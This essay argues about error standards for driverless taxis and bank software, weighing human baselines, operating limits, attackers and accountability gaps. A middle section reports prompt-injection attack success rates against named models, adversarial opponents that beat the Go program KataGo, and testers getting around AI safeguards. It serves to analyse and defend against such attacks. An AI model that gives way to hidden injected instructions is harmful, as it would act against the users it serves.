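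This study has limitations. The gaps between models at the 99 percent level were small: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. The scores came from predicted beliefs, not from watching people decide when to use a model, and all eight models are now old. The general point still matters for error standards, because people protect themselves against the errors they expect. Drivers leave more space behind a learner, and pedestrians wait when they see a driver looking at a phone.

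Suppose human drivers in the example city make 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and other people prevent a crash in 800 cases by braking, waiting or keeping their distance, which leaves the 200 serious crashes. If a fleet also made 1,000 dangerous errors, but its errors took people by surprise, they might prevent only 700 crashes, leaving 300. The fleet would have to make a third fewer errors than human drivers to cause only 200 crashes.

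People's surprise at the cars' errors is a good reason to hold the fleet to a lower error rate, but only if the city's limit applies to errors. If the limit applies to serious crashes, the 300 crashes already include those caused by surprise, and an extra margin would count them twice. The adjustment belongs in simulations and closed-course tests, where no real people have to react to the cars' errors.

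Crash counts leave out some of the burdens that unexpected failures place on other people. If road crews stop trusting cones to keep driverless cars out, they may have to park a truck at each end of every closure. A driver behind a robotaxi may leave a longer gap in case it brakes unnecessarily. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites research at the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects beside the road.

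Supervisors have the same difficulty. A remote assistant monitoring many cars has to know which one needs attention, and software that has not recognized a construction zone would not normally request help. Passengers may be able to do even less. Slade wrote afterwards that he had "felt utterly helpless", according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

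People can become less surprised by self-driving cars over time, however. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a pedestrian who has learned how one behaves at a crossing knows a good deal about how the others will behave, which is not true of human drivers. A software update may make some of that knowledge out of date, which is a reason to require companies to announce changes that other road users would notice.

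### People are unreliable in unusual conditions too

A driving examiner never sees the candidate drunk or driving home after a night shift, and seldom in fog, so a pass is poor evidence of how the candidate will drive in those conditions. People and animals also learn shortcuts, as machines do. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the color of its walls but were smelling the paint. They also compare shortcut learning to students who memorize facts for an exam without understanding the subject. A learner driver who has practiced only the local test route might pass in much the same way.

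This objection weakens the second premise without refuting it. Human drivers' lapses are already part of the human baseline, and most people know roughly when to expect them, such as outside a bar at closing time. But the taxi that lost track of a police officer behind a truck would surprise almost everyone.

The law deals with human weaknesses by restricting who can drive and when, rather than by requiring everyone to crash less often at all times. It bans drunk driving, limits truck drivers' hours and, in many places, keeps new drivers off the road late at night. A city that barred driverless cars from conditions they handle badly would be treating them much as it already treats people. By the same reasoning, if the cars have a good record in the dark, the city should welcome them at the hours when human drivers are most likely to be drunk or tired.

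Another objection is that a company with a long record doesn't need to infer anything from a test. Suppose 1 percent of miles in the example city involve something unusual, such as roadworks or an emergency, and human drivers have 20 serious crashes in those ten million miles and 180 in the other 990 million, which makes the unusual miles about eleven times as dangerous. If Waymo's 271 million miles had the same mix, about 2.7 million of them were unusual. A fleet that was 15 times worse than people in unusual conditions would have had about 80 serious crashes in those 2.7 million miles, whereas Waymo had about three in all 271 million.

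This is a strong reply, and it works even if nobody has listed the unusual conditions, because a record on ordinary roads includes whatever happened there. But it covers only the kinds of driving in the record. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars entered the construction zones, and its cities get little or no snow. Waymo has also repeatedly kept its cars out of risky conditions, for example by restricting driving in bad weather after the San Antonio flood. The record is therefore much weaker evidence that the cars would be safe without those restrictions than that they are safe with them.

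New companies have no such record. California requires them to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to offer a service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each stage is as far as a resident of the example city drives in five years, and far more than any person has to drive to get a license. It is still too short to measure a crash rate, because human drivers would have a serious crash in only about one in 100 stretches of that length. If a certain kind of emergency scene takes up one mile in 10,000, each stage would include about five miles of it.

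### Limits on where a machine may drive

Suppose a new fleet would have 18 serious crashes in the example city's 990 million ordinary miles, 90 percent fewer than human drivers, but 300 in the ten million unusual miles. If it did all the driving, it would have 318 crashes, far more than human drivers. Requiring it to halve its crash rate in ordinary conditions would prevent only nine of them. Leaving the unusual miles to people would cut the total to 38. When a machine is good in some conditions and bad in others, limiting where it operates can prevent far more harm than lowering its error rate everywhere.

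Regulators already work partly in this way. California permits a driverless car company to operate within an *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which its cars may drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* says the DMV approved an expanded domain in November 2025 that included San Diego and Sacramento. The freeway ban removed one part of that permission but still let the cars drive on surface streets.

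The main difficulty is that the company must know when the limit applies. A map shows where the freeways are, but no map reliably shows where a crew has put out cones in the last hour. That may be why Waymo's narrower restriction of November 6 didn't stop three more cars from entering closed lanes, and why the effective limit turned out to be the whole freeway network. Such a broad limit excludes many miles that the cars would have driven well, so a city should narrow it as soon as the evidence allows.

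Under California's rules, local emergency officials can keep driverless cars out of some unfamiliar conditions by declaring a temporary zone that the cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. This should help with a long fire or a parade, but a zone would have come too late for the Zoox taxi, which reached the fire before anyone had closed the lanes.

An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that a company should have to show that its cars can drive and also that they notice when a situation is outside their normal range, do something safe by default and let authorized people intervene. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA hopes to complete competency standards for driverless cars before President Trump's term ends. Those standards could include such a test. But a company that knew the test in advance could train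 its cars to pass it, and the result would then be weak evidence of how they handle other situations. Examiners could instead lay out roadworks that the company had never seen, with different cones, signs and lighting each time, and check whether the cars slowed down or stopped. A good result would be better evidence of general competence than another million ordinary miles.

No boundary will keep the cars out of every unusual condition, and this can justify a lower crash limit in ordinary driving. Suppose the council expects the fleet to have 60 serious crashes a year in unusual conditions it can't avoid, where human drivers would have 20. If human drivers would have another 180 in ordinary conditions, the fleet matches them only if it has at most 140 there. That limit is 22 percent below the human figure, and it depends on the 60, which is a guess. As the fleet drives through more of the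 city's roadworks and emergencies, the council can replace the guess with a count and adjust the limit.

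## Errors that an adversary can cause

Computer scientists use the term *adversary* for a person who tries to make a machine fail. An adversary looks for cases that the machine handles badly and then produces more of them. The machine's error rate on these cases can be far higher than on ordinary ones. The example city can replace its guess about crashes at roadworks with a count because roadworks don't change in response to the cars, whereas an adversary chooses cases in response to how the machine behaves.

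Suppose a bank uses software to check 100,000 payment requests a month. The software wrongly approves 0.1 percent of ordinary requests. Fraudsters have designed 0.5 percent of the requests to deceive it, and it approves 80 percent of those. If e is the ordinary error rate, e′ the rate under attack and a the share of cases under attack, then:

overall error rate = (1 − a)e + a·e′

The software makes about 100 errors on the 99,500 ordinary requests and 400 on the 500 fraudulent ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.5 percent, five times the rate that a test on ordinary requests alone would show.

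An adversary can also reverse the result of a comparison between software and people. Suppose human clerks wrongly approve 0.4 percent of ordinary requests and 10 percent of fraudulent ones. They would make about 448 errors a month, roughly 50 fewer than the software, even though the software's error rate on ordinary requests is a quarter of theirs.

The bank can't treat a as fixed, either. Fraudsters who learn that the software approves 80 percent of their requests will send more of them. If they raise their share of requests to 2 percent, the software makes about 1,700 errors a month. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when errors come from an adversary than when they are accidents. The rule of three assumes a constant chance of failure, and an adversary can change that chance quickly.

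### Why copies are worth attacking

In *Class Breaks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) explains how one flaw can expose every computer that shares it. A burglar who picks one mechanical lock still has to pick the next, but a flaw in the design of an electronic hotel lock can let an attacker open every door fitted with it and pass the method on to people with no skill. Schneier calls this a *class break*. He compares burglaries, which happen to one house at a time, with floods, which reach the whole neighbourhood or nobody. A class break can affect everyone at once, as a flood does, but the attacker can also study the defences first.

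The failures of a fleet's cars are already correlated, and an adversary can also choose when they happen. He gains more if the same trick works on many targets. If an attempt costs him c, succeeds with probability e′ and earns him G when it succeeds, attacking is profitable when e′ × G is greater than c. At $5 an attempt and $1,000 a success, more than one attempt in 200 must succeed. If the same trick then works on 1,000 other accounts, a success is worth about $1 million, and the attack is profitable if more than one attempt in 200,000 succeeds.

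Software can also make it easy for an attacker to keep trying. A clerk who spots a clumsy fraud will be wary of the next request from the same person, but software treats the twentieth attempt like the first unless the company keeps track of failed ones. The clearest measurements are of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a strong attack on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100.

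If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 38 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 99 percent chance within 100. The real figures are lower, probably because the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries. Even so, we can learn little about safety from the success rate per attempt unless we also know how many attempts an attacker gets.

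### The Go programs

In the board game Go, the two error rates can be far apart. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays much better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it, with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs beat that opponent. It won by steering KataGo into a kind of position that the program misjudged. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

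Letting KataGo search longer helped only a little. It still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched so deeply that a move would take over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer to win over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Go players later beat several other leading programs with the same strategy.

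KataGo's developers then began some of its training games from positions like those in the attack. A later version won all 50 of its test games against the original opponent. After the opponent trained further, it won 47 percent of its games against that same version, even though KataGo was searching more deeply.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: KataGo's continuing training on known attacks, nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other, and a network of a different design. When the defended programs searched deeply, newly trained opponents beat them in 56, 42 and 78 percent of games respectively. The defences made attacks harder. An opponent that beat the nine-round program 81 percent of the time won only 4 percent of games when the program searched eight times as much. But none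 of the programs became as hard to trick as a human, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the trap.

These researchers could query KataGo as often as they liked, so their results show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often attacks happen. They also found that defending against a *fixed* attack takes little effort. A program can therefore pass a test made up of known attacks and still lose to a new one.

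### Whether newer systems resist attack better

The best systems have improved a great deal since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

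These rates could overstate or understate the risk in everyday use. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers seldom have that information. But in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final message also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

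The competition also suggests that a class break can affect models from more than one company. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, although there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

By July 2026, prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15, down from 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier 2026) quotes these figures, along with a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts for the best model from any other company. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent, barely below its predecessor's 20.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to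 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2 percent of similar scenarios, and it is weaker evidence about attackers who try something new.

Other systems are much easier to attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents from several model families and found that attacks compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average. The rate was 8.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9 percent for a small Gemini model. An attack can also disrupt an agent's work without taking control of it. Haiku completed 75 percent of its tasks without an attack and about 53 percent under attack.

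The British government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from using AI for harm, such as making biological weapons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get around the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get around the second's. But the institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

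### How people compare

People also fail under attack, as when fraudsters deceive them or criminals bribe or threaten them. Some of these methods don't work on software, which has no debts to exploit or family to threaten. A fair comparison needs a value of e′ for humans. The nearest measure comes from simulated phishing, in which researchers or employers send staff fake emails that try to make them click a link or reveal a password. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a study in which employees received more than 13,000 such emails over 12 months, starting before any training to provide a baseline.

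The success rates of such emails are not directly comparable with those in the competition. Many phishing tests make people look worse by counting a click as a failure even if it does no harm, whereas an AI agent in the competition failed only if it carried out the harmful action. But people also look better because phishing researchers usually write their emails in advance, while the competition's participants could revise a failed attack and try again. To compare clerks and software properly, the bank would have to give both the same fraudulent requests and let the same attackers improve them for the same number of hours.

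The two risks are easier to compare in structure than in size. Suppose each of a bank's 100 clerks has a 2 percent chance of falling for a certain fraud. A fraudster who tries all of them has an 87 percent chance of deceiving at least one, so people are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. But he has probably deceived only one or two clerks, and any of the others may report him. The phishing researchers designed their study to reduce the risk that employees would warn one another, which could spoil the test. If the clerks are instead copies of one program, an attack that works once is likely to work again until the bank changes the software. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models that had been hardest to beat, at least half worked again.

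Employers already deal with people's susceptibility to deception separately from their ordinary mistakes. They train staff to recognize fraud. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 experiment in which people who received mindfulness training were less likely to fall for a fake email ten days later than people who received rule-based training or none. Banks also require a second person to approve large payments. Neither measure requires clerks to make fewer typing errors, so a bank that requires security measures for its software is not applying a double standard.

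### What to require of the machine

In the bank example, halving the software's ordinary error rate prevents about 50 errors a month. Lowering its error rate on fraudulent requests from 80 to 70 percent prevents just as many. If the software made no ordinary errors, it would still make 400 errors a month on fraudulent requests. A stricter limit on ordinary errors therefore helps against attacks only if the changes made to meet it also make the machine harder to attack.

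Larger models might resist adversaries better, up to a point. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models by giving them worked examples, some with wrong labels. Models that did badly even with correct examples had almost no resistance to wrong ones, and among the competent models, those with more capacity resisted better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that altered pictures misled the smallest image-recognition models nearly half the time and the largest less than 15 percent of the time. But these rates are averages over random noise, masks and ready-made sets of altered pictures, so they are closer to a test of unfamiliar conditions than to an attack by someone who studies the model.

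When people carry out the attacks, a model's capability is only weakly linked to its resistance. Across the 13 models in the competition, better scores on a hard science test went with slightly lower attack success (a correlation of −0.31), but this could easily be due to chance. Even if the pattern is real, it would explain only about a tenth of the differences between models, and UK AISI got almost the same figure from another competition. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of one model and found that the middle one was generally the hardest to attack. KataGo was already better than any human at Go when it lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

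Direct work on security can protect a system much more than switching to a newer model. In Anthropic's tests of attacks on its browser assistant, improved safeguards around the model cut the success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8 to 2.0 percent for the older Sonnet 4. The older model with the improved safeguards was therefore much safer against these attacks than the newer one without them. VentureBeat reports a similar drop for Opus 4.8, from 31.5 to 0.5 percent.

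A strict limit on ordinary errors can make a system less secure. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to resist attacks may make it worse at ordinary work. Suppose the bank could buy a hardened version of its software that wrongly approves 0.15 percent of ordinary requests, up from 0.1 percent, but only 20 percent of fraudulent ones. It would make about 250 errors a month, half as many as the original. If the bank allowed an error rate of at most 0.12 percent on ordinary requests, it would reject the hardened version and keep the original.

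If the bank can't reduce the software's 400 errors on fraudulent requests, it could still justify a lower limit of 48 ordinary errors, so that the software's total matches the clerks' 448. The city made the same kind of allowance for emergencies its fleet can't avoid. This reasoning is sound as long as a, the fraudulent share of requests, stays at 0.5 percent, but fraudsters control that share. If they double it, the software makes 800 errors on fraudulent requests alone while the clerks make about 500 in total, and no limit on ordinary errors can make up the difference.

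The bank would do better to require a test under attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends adaptive tests, in which testers look for new attacks as well as repeating old ones. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A regulator could limit e′ within a given number of attempts, or set a minimum number of hours that skilled testers must need to break the system. Either rule would probably lower a as well, since fewer attacks would be worth attempting.

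For driverless cars, the greatest danger is a class break. Schneier wrote that such cars will be much safer than human drivers "until suddenly they're not". As with an accidental fleet-wide fault, a lower limit on ordinary crashes would not prevent such an attack. The example city could instead hire people to attack the fleet's systems before it grants a licence and after major updates, and require that no single instruction can reach every car at once. The second rule would make it harder for a company to correct its whole fleet in a day, since that requires the kind of access an attacker would want.

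## What is lost when no person can be held responsible

When a hacker makes a driverless taxi crash, the police have someone to look for. When the taxi crashes because of a fault that nobody planted and nobody found in testing, there may be no one to blame. Some people think that this is itself a reason to tolerate fewer crashes by machines:

1. When a human errs, somebody can answer for the harm.
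2. When a machine errs, there may be nobody who can.
3. A harm that nobody can answer for is worse, or less acceptable, than the same harm with a responsible person.
4. So a city should tolerate fewer harms from machines than from humans.

If this argument works, it applies even to a fleet whose crash rate the city knows exactly, whereas more data would weaken an argument based on a short record.

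### What accountability does

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to prison. Because one person does all of this, accountability can look like a single thing, but it does at least four jobs:

- It deters the driver, and others who hear about the case, from driving drunk.
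- It compensates the pedestrian.
- It condemns what the driver did.
- It gives the pedestrian an explanation of what happened, from someone who has to answer her questions.

Replacing a person with a machine can disrupt some functions of holding someone responsible and leave others intact. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Parking tickets don't have this problem because the registered owner has to pay them no matter who parked the car. Popular Science reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065 in fines. California has since created a "notice of noncompliance" for moving violations by driverless cars. It carries no fine, but regulators can count it against the company's permit.

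The lack of a driver to punish is not much of a problem for deterrence. We punish drivers partly to reduce crashes. If a driverless fleet crashes less than human drivers do, the city already has that benefit, even if nobody goes to prison. Treating the missing deterrent as an extra harm would count the same crashes twice. A company that faces no penalty may let its safety work slip, but that is a reason to penalize the company, not to change the error limit.

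Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, arguing that people already hold machines to a far higher standard of accountability than humans. Cameras record what a driverless car did, the company's name is on the side, and engineers can change the software or take the car off the road, whereas a hit-and-run driver may never be found. Masley thinks social punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behavior, and that we therefore lose little if we can't punish a computer. He is right that a driverless car is easier to identify and withdraw, but he is too confident that engineers can correct its behavior, as Waymo's failed freeway update showed.

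His argument also will not persuade anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve condemnation whatever its effects. Compensation is less of a problem, because a company, an insurer or a public fund can pay. The argument for a stricter standard therefore depends mostly on condemnation and explanation.

### How a machine could leave nobody responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. We normally divide responsibility for a machine this way. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

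A machine that learns while people are using it upsets this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not control what the elevator did, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The error is not a defect in the usual sense either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks that society won't give such machines up, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

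Driverless taxis fit this description only partly. Their software changes in releases that the company can test beforehand, so the company has more control than the elevator's manufacturer. But nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network how it will respond to every scene, so the company may still be unable to predict a particular mistake.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stronger conclusion, that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the aircraft learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer. Yet Sparrow thinks the soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible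 for the deaths and why they happened.

He allows that even a just war will involve some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he rejects a way of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible. That distinction matters for cars too, although not all of his premises carry over. One of them concerns what an army owes the people it sets out to kill, and a city that licenses taxis does not set out to kill anyone.

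Danaher argues that when people suffer harm, they look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and experiments show that they will punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves. A robot can't deserve punishment. Its makers usually won't either, he thinks, because punishment requires an intention to harm, recklessness or gross negligence. Large teams build such machines, so any remaining blame is spread thinly over many people. He calls the resulting unsatisfied wish to punish a *retribution gap*.

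Danaher doesn't say that this makes the harm worse, and he concedes that from a strict retributive point of view there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people may make scapegoats of programmers, or lose faith in the law when there is no one to punish. These are reasons to protect innocent employees and to explain court decisions. A lower crash limit would reduce these risks only by reducing the number of cases. He also warns that placing too much responsibility on manufacturers could delay cars that would save lives.

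### People who could answer for a machine

Several philosophers reply that the gap is much smaller than it looks. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that a driverless car acts in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage it, rather than on its own, and that the useful question is which of those people is most responsible. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer likewise think our ordinary ways of assigning responsibility still apply. The Austin taxi that passed a school bus fits this view well, because the remote assistant, the engineers who wrote the software and the managers who chose to rely on remote answers all played a part.

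However, a person in the chain does not necessarily deserve blame. The assistant, who was in another state, gave a wrong answer, but she would also be the easiest person to blame for everything. Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies to her as much as to any programmer.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the debate between people who want to halt AI because of the responsibility gap and people who want to bridge it. He argues that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. His argument is plausible for explanation and compensation, which a company can provide without having done anything wrong. It is less plausible for condemnation, because a flexible practice can't make anyone deserve punishment for a fault no one could have foreseen.

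Simpson and Müller (2015) give a more useful reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller answer that the adults who arm the children are plainly responsible, just as someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets her go out alone is negligent. By the same reasoning, a company that puts an inadequately tested car on the road is to blame for its crashes, even if each crash was unpredictable.

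Simpson and Müller compare the remaining case, a properly tested car, to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is at fault. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is at fault. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault.

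There is a circularity in the argument for a stricter standard, because whether anybody is to blame depends partly on what the standard was. If the example city allows a fleet 200 serious crashes a year and the company meets every other requirement, nobody may be to blame for the 190 that happen. If the city allows 100, the company has broken the rule. So the city can't justify a limit of 100 on the grounds that nobody would be to blame for crashes under a limit of 200. A limit of zero would ensure that someone was always to blame, but only for failing to prevent every serious crash, which is impossible.

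Simpson and Müller support holding military robots to a stricter standard than human armies. The robots must put civilians at less risk than a human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They base this standard on taking reasonable precautions and sharing risk fairly, and they accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault.

### The drunk driver, the fainting driver and the faulty car

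Suppose three pedestrians in the example city suffer the same injury. A drunk driver hits one. A driver who has never been ill faints at the wheel and hits another. A driverless taxi hits the third because of a fault that careful testing could not have revealed.

| | Drunk driver | Driver who faints | Taxi with an unforeseeable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would punishment help to prevent another crash? | Often | No | No, though new software might |
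| Who could pay? | The driver or an insurer | An insurer | The company or an insurer |
| Who deserves condemnation? | The driver | Nobody | Nobody |
| What explanation could the pedestrian get? | The driver's account of a choice | A medical one | A technical one, if engineers find the fault |

The fainting driver shows that the first premise is false as it stands, because some human errors leave nobody to blame. Matthias notes that society blames no one for such accidents and shares the cost. People also don't demand that crashes caused by fainting be rarer than crashes caused by drinking. A city may take away the licence of a driver who has already had a blackout, but it does so because he is more likely to crash, which is also a reason to take away a reckless driver's licence.

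The same case counts against the third premise. Suppose the city can afford to prevent either one crash caused by a drunk driver or one equally bad crash caused by a driver who faints. If the lack of a culprit made a harm worse, the city should prevent the fainting crash, but it is hard to see why it should. Many people would say the drunk driver's victim has suffered something more, because another person has wronged her.

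A defender of the argument can reply that fainting is the wrong comparison. A driver who has fainted is no longer driving, whereas a driverless taxi that runs a red light is driving badly, and a person who drove like that would usually be at fault. On this view, the objection is to replacing drivers who could answer for their errors with machines whose errors nobody can answer for, not to blameless harms in general. This is a better argument, and it describes what philosophers usually mean by a responsibility gap.

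But it still has to explain what the third pedestrian has lost that the second has not. Both are hurt, and neither has anyone to blame. The only difference is that the third would probably have had someone to blame if a person had been driving the taxi. That is a fact about a crash that didn't happen, and it doesn't make her injury or situation any worse than the second pedestrian's.

The defender could instead follow Sparrow and object to the practice as a whole. A road system in which somebody can usually answer for a crash may be better than one in which nobody usually can, even if no single victim is worse off. People might trust it more, or feel that their lives are taken more seriously. Even if this is true, a lower crash rate wouldn't meet the objection, because if nobody can answer for any of the fleet's crashes, the practice has the same flaw with 20 crashes a year as with 200. Sparrow's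 remedy is a ban rather than a stricter error standard.

Few of the failures that Waymo has reported fit the third column of the table. The school-bus and closed-lane errors both continued after Waymo knew of them and had tried to fix them. These cases are more like that of a driver who has blacked out once and keeps driving. He may not deserve much blame if a doctor told him he was cured, but he can no longer say that nobody could have known. A company may be blameless when a fault first appears but deserve serious blame if it keeps recurring.

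### Whether fewer crashes could make up for a missing culprit

Victims may find the lack of a culprit painful even if their wish to punish someone is unjustified. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind this wish cannot justify punishing anyone for a robot's harm when nobody is clearly to blame. Even if that is right, we can suppose that a missing culprit adds to the harm of a crash, and that fewer crashes can offset this added harm.

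Let g be the extra harm, as a fraction of the harm done by the crash itself. Suppose that b of the human drivers' 200 serious crashes a year have no culprit. If none of the fleet's crashes has a culprit, the fleet does no more harm than human drivers as long as its number of crashes is no more than:

(200 + b × g) / (1 + g)

The value of b depends on what counts as having a culprit. If any careless driver will do, b might be 20. If the culprit has to deserve punishment, as in Danaher's argument, b is much larger, because he excludes drivers who were merely negligent. A driver who glances at the radio and misses a red light may owe his victim a great deal without deserving prison. Suppose that only 60 of the 200 crashes involve drink or recklessness, so that b is 140. The limits would then be roughly these:

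| Extra harm from a missing culprit | Limit if any careless driver counts (b = 20) | Limit if the culprit must deserve punishment (b = 140) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| A tenth of the crash's own harm | 184 | 195 |
| A quarter | 164 | 188 |
| As much again | 110 | 170 |
| So much that nothing else matters | 20 | 140 |

The last row shows that even a council that cared only about crashes without a culprit would have to allow the fleet 20 a year, because human drivers already cause that many. Waymo's cars, with about 10 a year by the company's own figures, would pass even if nobody could be held responsible for any of them. This argument can plausibly support a margin of at most about 10 or 20 percent, and only with a generous guess at g.

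Other considerations make the margin smaller. If half the fleet's crashes are somebody's fault, the limit in the quarter row rises from 164 to about 182. The calculation also leaves out the harm of being wronged. If being the victim of someone's carelessness is as bad as having nobody to blame, every crash carries the same extra harm and the limit goes back to 200.

Having no one to hold responsible can even be a benefit. A person who kills a child through a moment's inattention may never recover, and using a machine spares someone that. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher later argued that we should sometimes welcome gaps in responsibility. This is easiest to accept for choices in which every option harms someone. It would not justify a company's avoiding questions about its testing.

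The most plausible loss for victims is an explanation of what happened. A reader commenting on Masley's post argues that a driver's account of running over a cat, even if partly reconstructed, comes from thoughts he really had, while an AI asked about its mistake may produce a convincing story unconnected to what happened inside it. This is a good reason not to ask the machine, but investigators of a self-driving taxi crash can use the car's cameras and records, which aren't distorted by a driver's faulty memory or fear of prison, and can replay the scene in a simulator. They may learn more than any driver could tell them, or they may learn that a neural network misjudged a shape and never find out why.

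A company that halved its crashes could still refuse to tell the next victim anything. The city should therefore make the company's licence conditional on publishing the cause of every serious crash, or admitting that the cause is unknown. It could also require a senior manager to answer the victim's questions in person. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further for military robots. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. That person could apologize, resign and make sure the victim was paid. But agreeing to take the blame for a fault that nobody could have foreseen doesn't make someone guilty of it, so the proposal wouldn't satisfy anyone who insists that the guilty must suffer.

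## Whether liability and compensation can replace a responsible person

A company can pay for a crash even when nobody deserves to be punished for it. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for a harm, could therefore serve some of the purposes of holding a person responsible, which are to deter carelessness, compensate the victim, answer for wrongdoing and explain what happened. The more of these purposes it can serve, the weaker the case for requiring self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers merely because nobody is to blame for their crashes.

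### Deterrence when the company pays

Suppose the example city's taxi company could prevent one crash a year with a fix that costs $300,000 a year. The crash would do $1 million of harm, counting pain and lost earnings as well as medical bills. If the company has to pay for all of that harm, the fix leaves it $700,000 a year better off, so it buys the fix. If it has to pay for only a quarter, it saves $250,000 in damages, $50,000 less than the fix costs, so it doesn't.

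If a precaution costs C and prevents harm worth H, a company that bears a share s of the harm will buy it when s × H is greater than C. A company that bears all the harm (s = 1) buys exactly the precautions that prevent more harm than they cost. A city that weighed injuries against costs would choose the same precautions, so it would not need a separate error standard.

Suppose a fleet that did all the city's driving would have 50 serious crashes a year without special precautions, and the company could add any of these:

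| Precaution | Cost a year | Crashes prevented | Cost per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better braking software | $2 million | 20 | $100,000 |
| More remote staff | $3 million | 10 | $300,000 |
| Extra sensors | $8 million | 10 | $800,000 |
| A much lower top speed | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |

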